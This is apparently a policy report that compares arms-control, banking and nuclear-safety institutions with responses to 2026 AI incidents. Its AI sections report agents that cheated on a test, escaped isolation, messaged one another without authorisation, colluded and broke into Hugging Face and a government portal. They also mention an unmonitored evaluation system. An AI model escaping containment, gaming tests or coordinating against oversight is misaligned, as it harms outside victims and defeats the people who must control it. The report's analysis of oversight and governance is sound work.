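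The most specific American charge is that China set off an explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT in June 2020, about 1/1,500 the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The CTBT's monitoring network is running and works better than the treaty's negotiators expected, but its data from that day are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors can't visit the site because the treaty isn't in force. American and Soviet negotiators faced a very similar problem in 1958.

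In May 2026, France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers discuss how to improve detection of small nuclear tests, and the five held unpublicised talks in New York in October. American officials also said they had been talking quietly with China. But in the same week as the New York meeting, the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

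The United States has a selfish reason to keep the testing moratorium. It has conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and so has the most data. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the country resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up.

### The loosening of the bank rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, less than ten years after Lehman Brothers failed, Congress raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion. Members of both parties supported the change, partly because mid-sized banks had argued that rules written for Wall Street were costing them too much. Congress left most of the act in place, including its rules on derivatives.

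In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop a wider run. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and softer supervision had made the problems harder to correct. That July regulators proposed that large banks hold more capital, then retreated when the banks objected. Because the government had contained the damage, new rules were easier to resist, as they had been after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

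### Why some arrangements lasted

The arrangements that have survived between rival states mostly require little of either side and help both about equally. Russia, for example, gains nothing by hiding a missile launch that American satellites will see anyway, and it wants American launches announced too. Each of the treaties that ended prevented a government from doing something it had come to want to do. This explanation fits the ABM Treaty best, because by 2001 the United States could afford new missile defences and Russia could hardly match them.

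This explanation fits New START less well, since the treaty set the same limits for both countries. The larger change was the growth of a third arsenal, China's. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and consider treaties between two countries inadequate for that reason. The ban on atmospheric tests also fits poorly, because it limits weapons and has lasted. Its members could still test underground, and the nuclear powers later learned to maintain their warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. A weapons limit seems easier to keep if governments have another way to get most of what it forbids.

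How long an agreement lasts also depends on whether it renews by default. New START would end unless both governments acted, whereas the Incidents at Sea Agreement renews itself unless one of them objects. Suppose that in a bad year each government has an 80 per cent chance of being willing to sign a new agreement and a 5 per cent chance of wanting to withdraw from an existing one. If the governments decide independently, a treaty that needs new signatures that year has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent chance of surviving, while one that continues by default has a 0.95 × 0.95 chance, or about 90 per cent.

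A permanent staff helps, but it can't save a treaty that a great power wants to leave. New START ended despite having inspectors and a joint commission, while the ban on atmospheric tests has survived without either. Staff seem more useful for keeping work going while governments quarrel. The CTBT's monitors have worked for decades although the treaty has never entered into force, and naval delegations still met in 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) warns that a government can lose the trained people, routines and professional relationships it needs to negotiate at all. If so, a successor to New START may take longer to negotiate than the political disagreements alone would suggest.

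Some reforms also create their own defenders. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied major American laws after Congress passed them and found that they lasted when they broke up the old arrangement of interests and gave people and companies reasons to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation lasted because new carriers and new ways of running an airline developed under it. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions but left the lobbyists in place, and they won new exemptions.

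Patashnik's account fits the domestic institutions well. Pilots want to keep the protection that the aviation reporting system gives them, and reactor owners' insurance depends on belonging to their institute. Clearing houses earn fees on the derivatives that Dodd-Frank requires traders to clear, but few organised groups gained from the stricter supervision of mid-sized banks. Arms control has weak defenders by this standard, because everybody benefits only a little from a lower risk of nuclear war, and few voters or companies would notice any difference the day after a treaty expired.

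The law professor John Coffee put more weight on fading attention. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) he described a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover. Public anger briefly outweighs the financial industry's lobbying, but the public is large and hard to organise, and it loses interest while the industry keeps its lobbyists. Congress raised the bank threshold six years later, as his account predicted. His account doesn't explain the ABM Treaty, which lasted through years when few people thought about it and ended because a new president opposed it.

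Even so, most international organisations have survived. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, found in *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) that more than a third of those created since 1815 had ended. Wars and other outside shocks were a leading cause, and organisations were more likely to end if they were young, had few members or lacked a central structure. Her data cover formal organisations, not hotlines or treaties between two countries. If her findings also apply to those, an arrangement with two members and no secretariat should be fragile, which makes the long life of the Incidents at Sea Agreement more impressive.

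The institutions that followed an accident or a scare have mostly outlived the missile treaties, which came from long bargaining. Governments that act quickly after a scare tend to choose undemanding measures, which last longer whatever their origin, so this pattern doesn't show that fear makes institutions durable. The bank rules followed a real disaster, yet Congress began to loosen them within eight years.

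An institution's survival is also poor evidence that it is useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged that nearly two-fifths of the international economic organisations she studied still existed but made little progress towards their goals. The hotline is harder to judge, because it is supposed to be idle most of the time. Suppose that three crises in sixty years each carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war without a hotline and a 1 per cent chance with one. The chance of avoiding war in all three would be about 94 per cent without the hotline and 97 per cent with it. Sixty years would probably pass without a nuclear war in either case, so historians could not tell from that record that the hotline had halved the danger at very little cost.

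## What has followed the AI incidents of 2026?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's computers during a test. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code. The attack and the disclosures that followed drew responses from rival companies, US states and eventually the presidents of the United States and China. These responses are too recent to count as durable, but we can compare them with the historical cases by how quickly they came and what they require anyone to do.

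### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses and had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they were trying to cheat on the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold related material, broke into its systems and obtained information that helped them score higher. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It did not know whose agents were responsible until five days later, when OpenAI identified them as its own.

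On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports METR's finding that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Over 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents first found ways to communicate in May. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation on 5 July that happened to cut the agents off from one another, but the staff did not know about the messages or understand their significance. By 8 July the agents were in contact again. OpenAI had a warning before the attack but did not recognise it, much like the organisations in Scott Sagan's study of nuclear command.

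The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done far more damage. The attack fits the definition of a warning shot well, but it is harder to call a near-catastrophe because a break-in at a company that stores datasets had no obvious route to a very large disaster.

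Many people called the incident a warning shot within days, and OpenAI used the same term in its August account. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, called it an important wake-up call. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that it looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Staff had tried to patch each weakness as they found it. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that it had shut down a different internal model after realising that the model had left its test environment. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed a similar case, which it noticed when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

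The earlier escapes had led to repairs, as the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 did. The July attack was different because it had a victim outside the company. It also nearly met Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since the public and most policymakers learned of it at the same time.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal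 for health statistics on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to tell him. The agent had not reached any personal information. The next day OpenAI said that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site.

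### A quiet August and a busy week in September

The table lists the main responses with dates, counted from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI and METR publish their accounts | None |
| 25 September | 66 | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | A political promise |
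| 26 September | 67 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | None |
| 28 September | 69 | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies join a White House accord | None |
| 15 October | 86 | Anthropic gives METR staff access to its work | A private arrangement |
| Mid-November | about 115 | OpenAI announces four outside assessors | Private agreements |
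| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI | A court can order remedies if the state wins |

Four of the eight responses came within five days in late September. That was two months after the first disclosure but only days after Google and the Australian government made theirs. AI companies, like governments after floods, may act only after several events. The Chinese president's visit to Washington that week could also explain the US–China announcement, but not OpenAI's decisions.

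OpenAI paused its training the day after it disclosed its agents' use of government websites. Two days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model was much better at completing tasks but that it had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Both decisions put OpenAI at a disadvantage against strong competitors, and no law required them. Neither lasted long, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the delay. A pause gives researchers time to correct one model but does not oblige anyone to pause again.

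The outside assessors are closer to a safety institution. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access to its work. Anthropic can require them to remove narrow pieces of information from a report but cannot stop them from publishing it. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. These assessors also publish independently, within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

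AI companies admitted outside assessors without waiting for a law, as nuclear companies did with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. Unlike INPO, the AI assessors can make their findings public, but no insurer or regulator backs them. A company that dislikes an assessor's report can ignore it and could presumably end the agreement. The assessors might gain more influence if insurers or large customers began to rely on their findings.

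### American states and the White House

California and New York had already passed laws requiring large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but neither law required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. According to Booth, companies must report only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, thinks this threshold is so high that companies will report only the most serious incidents.

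Alex Bores, the state representative who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed. If he is right, the industry had already defeated a workable proposal before the incident. Political scientists who study policy windows would expect such a proposal to return after a scare, because its supporters can now point to a case it would have covered.

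A reporting rule with a high threshold loses most of the information from near misses. The errors that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 and the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody, so such a rule would not have covered them. Under the Californian and New York thresholds, an AI company could have dozens of escapes like the one in July without having to report any.

State attorneys general responded to the incidents with letters, which companies can answer as they please, and subpoenas for documents, which courts can enforce. On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is the response most likely so far to force OpenAI to act against its will. It could also make internal records public, since each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant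 documents from the other. But such cases often take years or end in a settlement, and a judgment against one company would not create a body to supervise the others.

The federal government chose a gentler approach. On 29 September six companies joined a voluntary accord with the White House. Such an accord can spread good practice quickly because nobody has to draft a statute or defend it in court, but a company that breaks it faces no penalty. A few days earlier, at his summit with Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

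Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, which became more likely to pass when Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, with control starting in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged strong legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. It found little sign that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election may therefore have opened a policy window for AI even though it wasn't about AI, just as Gorbachev's rise made a missile treaty possible for reasons that had little to do with the 1983 war scare.

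### Did European law require a report?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident counts as serious only if it has led to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

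The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly meet that definition, because it killed nobody and did not stop a hospital or power station. It might qualify if the data the agents reached included personal information, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Act's accompanying code of practice is easier to apply. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, and mentions cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it probably should have reported the attack within five days of learning that its agents were responsible. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, twelve days after the disclosure. It can now fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

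Companies may have no duty to report some of the other incidents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. Most of the incidents disclosed since July happened during tests. OpenAI's August account concerns a research model that only its own staff could use, so the company might claim the exemption even for the Hugging Face incident. A regulator could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the test moved into those conditions when the agents attacked a real company. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which did not happen here.

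The agent in the Australian portal reached only aggregate data about health spending and drug subsidies, and the attempt on the American civil rights office failed. Both incidents would probably also have done too little harm to count as serious under the Act, even if they had happened in Europe. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents similarly does not require a state to report a release too small to matter for another country's safety.

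### Rogue agents or careless companies?

Many critics think the story of AI escaping human control flatters the companies and misleads governments. Cris Thomas, a security specialist at the software company Semgrep, told Muncaster that people at OpenAI, not the AI, designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to continue after the first signs of trouble. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Booth that the kind of test environment OpenAI used is notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed off. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems, including those in nuclear plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet.

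This dispute affects which remedies governments choose. They may focus on research into controlling superintelligence or on summits between presidents if they believe that a machine with unprecedented abilities broke out of a sound container, but are more likely to write security standards and send inspectors if they believe that a company ran a dangerous test carelessly. According to Booth, no American law governs the security of models that a company uses only internally. An OpenAI employee told him that the company carefully monitored its agents on its internal coding platform but evaluated models on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. A regulator could require monitoring of that system without settling any question about the nature of AI.

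People who worry about loss of control reply that better security is necessary but may not be enough. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, supports stronger containment but thinks governments should also prepare for the best practices to fail. The OpenAI employee argued that nobody can patch every weakness a creative AI might find. METR's evidence that hundreds of agents cooperated without instruction also counts against treating the attack as an ordinary security lapse. OpenAI itself blamed four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to score well, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals.

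Both sides are partly right. Careless isolation and missing oversight made the attack possible, but the agents would not have carried it out if they had not tried to cheat. For now, the two views support many of the same first steps, such as stricter isolation of tests and continuous monitoring. They will diverge if a company follows good security practice and its agents escape anyway. Three Mile Island gives some reason to side with the critics on priorities, since the reforms to training and management that followed it were accompanied by large improvements at American plants.

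Another complaint is that the White House accord leaves AI companies to police themselves. Its defenders can point out that self-policing has worked in the nuclear industry, and that voluntary rules can keep up with a technology that changes every few months. But the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI companies compete much more directly than the utilities did, and so far an incident at one has not stopped work at the others.

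The companies' behavior over the summer supports both sides. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, though nobody appears to have been about to expose it. Google had at least 110 days to announce its model's attacks and did so only when a newspaper asked. When disclosure depends on goodwill, some companies can disclose promptly and others late, and the public cannot tell what remains undisclosed.

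Critics also accuse parts of the industry of using the incident to defend open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The defence is reasonable in some respects. The agents belonged to a company that keeps its most capable systems closed, so secrecy did not prevent the attack, and outside researchers can study an open model without asking permission. But OpenAI could shut its agents down once it understood what they were doing. If thousands of people had copied the same model, nobody could have withdrawn it or required all of them to monitor it. The attack shows that closed models can be dangerous, which is a reason to supervise the companies that build them, but it is little evidence of whether open models are safer. Businesses that distribute open models also have a commercial interest in defending them, just as OpenAI has an interest in emphasising how powerful its agents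 were.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a channel for the US and China to communicate about AI incidents (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

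The announcement came 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure, less than half the time governments needed to agree on the Chernobyl conventions. But in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed only to set up a channel, whereas the Chernobyl conventions were complete legal texts that defined who had to report what, and the 1963 hotline agreement included technical specifications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents ended their meetings without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

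Earlier talks and proposals had not produced a channel for AI incidents. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second formal round. That September, scientists from China and Western countries urged governments to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

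The final negotiations were quick. Shao and Feng (2026) reported in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* that on 7 September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in contact about AI. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept American restrictions on chip exports out of the proposal. By 25 September the two governments had agreed to it. Leaving out the chip dispute probably helped, as separating the hotline from general disarmament had in 1963.

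### Did the incidents bring it about?

There is some evidence that the summer's incidents prompted the proposal for an emergency channel between the United States and China. The two countries' presidents had already met once in 2026, before OpenAI's disclosure, without setting one up. The channel proposed after the incidents was specifically for incident alerts. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) linked it to risks such as agents that have escaped control. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, argued that both governments need to know at once when a model escapes, and described the channel as a first step towards making that possible. Its author talked to people involved in the negotiations and found them more optimistic than a few months earlier.

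The evidence is indirect, however. The sentences announcing the channel do not mention Hugging Face, and neither government has published records of why it agreed. Relations were also unusually warm, and most of the earlier crisis agreements between the two countries came when relations were improving, several of them around presidential visits. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials preparing for a summit need agreements that their leaders can announce, and a channel that was easy to set up and restricted neither country's AI industry would have been attractive for that reason alone.

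Most likely, the summit determined when the governments reached an agreement and the incidents helped determine its subject. Without the incidents, Trump and Xi might well still have announced a dialogue about AI, since the two governments had held talks on it in 2024, but they would have had less reason to add an alert system. The influence of the Hugging Face attack is also hard to separate from that of the events of September, since Google made its disclosure two days before Bessent's proposal and Australia made its own the day before the agreement.

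### What is an incident, and who would answer?

Bessent has said that the US and China should each be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The two governments have not publicly defined a reportable incident or explained who would staff the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not explained what either side should do after an alert. It summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

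The Australian case shows why this danger is real. An American company's agent entered a foreign government's system without anyone intending it. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, officials there would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence. A prompt message could have helped, but they might not have believed it. Such an intrusion is harder to recognize as an accident than a single stray missile because governments routinely break into one another's computers. An American official who blamed a runaway AI agent might sound as if he were covering up espionage. Technical records that the other side could check would make the message more convincing, though they might also reveal how the model or its safeguards worked. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that the two governments begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information,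 but he expects distrust to make even that difficult.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can alert another country. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal in June, but Albanese did not make the incident public until September. Hugging Face knew that it was under attack before OpenAI told anyone that its agents were responsible. American state laws do not require companies to report incidents of this size, so the US government could promise to warn China and still learn of an incident too late to do so. The channel would be more useful if each country first required its own companies to report incidents quickly.

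Yuyuan Tantian's suggestions for the November dialogue address these problems. It proposed that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would also agree on which events to report, how soon and with what information, and on penalties for failing to report. Penalties would go further than the nuclear accident agreements of 1971 and 1986, which contained none. They also seem unlikely to appeal to either government, since each would be agreeing to be punished for a private company's failure.

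The talks have so far run through trade negotiators, with Bessent leading the American side. That could protect the channel during political quarrels, when Chinese officials habitually cut off military contacts, but it could also expose it to disputes over tariffs and chips. Trade negotiators are also unlikely to be the right people to assess a technical alert in the middle of the night. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, quoted by ABC News, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. For AI, that would require named technical staff on each side who speak regularly, and the governments have not announced any.

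### Did the November dialogue take place?

The governments had promised another exchange on AI in November, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the next round of the new dialogue. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

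Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should be involved in every major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the Xinhua account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the incident channel. If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account contains no such military commitment.

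It is unclear whether officials held a formal round. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the discussions in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Without a published agenda or result, outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments made any progress on defining an incident.

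Abiri considers the channel a good first step but notes that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and sees current American policy as an obstacle. China's foreign ministry said in September that it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

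Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the future of their tariff truce, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect new American restrictions on AI chips to strain relations. The negotiators kept the chip dispute out of the incident channel in September, but the same officials handle both subjects. A breakdown in the trade talks could therefore delay the channel before anyone has used it.

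## Would a more serious AI warning shot lead to lasting safeguards?

The AI incidents disclosed since July 2026 did little lasting damage, and most of the responses so far have been voluntary. A worse incident might prompt a stronger response. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research organisation, surveyed about 360 foreign policy experts between April and June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9 per cent expected it to have little effect.

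The same experts were pessimistic about AI governance in 2035, giving its coherence a median rating of 29 on a scale from 0 to 100. Either they don't expect a serious accident by then, or they expect one to help only a little. Brandt and Segal's shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls an accident the most likely trigger for change. The answers don't fully support that claim, because respondents judged what an accident would do, not how likely one was. Most respondents also lived in North America.

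### Four views of what a disaster would do

Stuart Russell has described a chief executive who saw a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case. The argument is that officials ignore abstract dangers, but a disaster would end their doubts and lead them to impose strong rules. Companies cannot stop by themselves, on this view, because their rivals would overtake them. Russell told Gardels that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said they wanted to stop but would do so only if everyone else did.

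Chernobyl offers only weak support for the hope that a more serious AI warning shot would lead to lasting safeguards. The conventions that followed it dealt only with warnings and assistance, and governments refused compulsory safety standards even after the disaster. The historical record suggests that visible harm makes new rules possible, but it gives less reason to expect strong ones.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects much less from a disaster. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) draws on the response to COVID-19. Some scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people profit from this "gain-of-function" research, and an accident could start a pandemic. Soares reasoned that if governments would not ban it just after a pandemic had killed millions, they would not agree to restrain AI, where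 the commercial pressure to continue is enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

People who replied to Soares pointed to cases where governments had acted firmly. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it paid to secure former Soviet weapons before anyone had used a stolen one. COVID-19 is also a demanding test of whether governments act, because nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory, and a government that thinks it came from an animal market has no new reason to ban laboratory work. But some evidence fits Soares's pessimism. None of the relief laws that Congress passed in 2020 aimed to prevent another pandemic, and derivatives rules were loosened after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

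Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they add that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could use it as a reason to build stronger ones. For example, if a terrorist made a pathogen with an AI's help, a company might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They acknowledge that politicians might instead use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 2001 to justify doing so. But they think this would require people in many governments to be ready beforehand.

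Events in 2026 give some support to the worry that a scare can become an argument for racing ahead. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators at a 30 September hearing on attacks by AI agents disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. The Soviet Union similarly responded to the Cuban missile crisis partly by building more missiles. But OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into another company and still got caught, which shows that capable systems can fail in public, though not that the most dangerous future system would.

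Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents. After the 1967 Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring and redesign the cabin. AI developers do not understand their models this well, so they retrain them until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This seriously limits their ability to repair a model. It matters less for correcting failures by the people and systems around it, because investigators do not need to know how a model works to discover that nobody was monitoring a test.

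Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event serves as a warning only to people who are prepared to understand it. She imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and causes the deaths of several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators connect the deaths, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. She therefore wants campaigners to explain the danger before a disaster happens. She also finds it callous to hope for one.

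Near-miss experiments support her central premise, since people reacted differently to the same event depending on how they interpreted it. Even people who interpret an event identically can react very differently if their prior beliefs differ. In a study involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, sceptics said that AI disasters on the scale of 100,000 deaths would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. By Bayes' rule, this means they thought such disasters were about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. Somebody who started at 10 per cent and gave the evidence the same weight would move to about 22 per cent, so the event would alarm them but barely affect the sceptics.

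Elmore may overestimate how many people need to be prepared before a warning shot can lead to safeguards. American aviation got a reporting system after the crash of TWA flight 514 because investigators and regulators understood what had gone wrong, and most passengers didn't need to. But a pause in AI development would threaten many more interests than a reporting system did, and would probably need the wider support she is trying to build.

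A fourth view is that lasting safeguards don't require a disaster. In the past, politicians could wait for industrial accidents before acting because they were unlikely to be among the victims, but an AI that escaped human control might kill them too. Once they understand this, they should prepare for it in advance, as governments do for an attack by a hostile power.

Some of the relevant officials may already be worried. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security practitioners, found that 33 per cent expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain that control. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050.

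Forecasters also think governments may act before a major disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert also gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event did occur by then, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these last two estimates gives only about a 15 per cent chance of such an event by 2031, although combining medians in this way is rough.

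However, early government action does not necessarily make a technology safer. Governments took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had exploded one, and they first responded by racing to build it. On 12 June 2026, two days after the forecasting survey closed, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It acted quickly and without a disaster, but export controls restrict who may use a model and do not make the model safer. Leaders who see AI as they see a rival power may try to keep it from rivals.

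The four views conflict less if we separate the safeguards their supporters want. Soares and Elmore want governments to halt the most advanced development, and no near-catastrophe in the record has persuaded the leading countries to give up a technology they were competing to build. Reporting duties and outside testing are much smaller demands, and may already be popular. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of 1,007 likely American voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. Survey respondents often choose a middle option, so the result is better evidence of opposition to the two extremes than of support for any particular law.

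### How far does nuclear history apply to AI?

Most of the evidence about near-catastrophes comes from nuclear weapons and reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The lessons cover governing a technology in its early years, managing rivalry between states, designing international institutions and regulating safety domestically.

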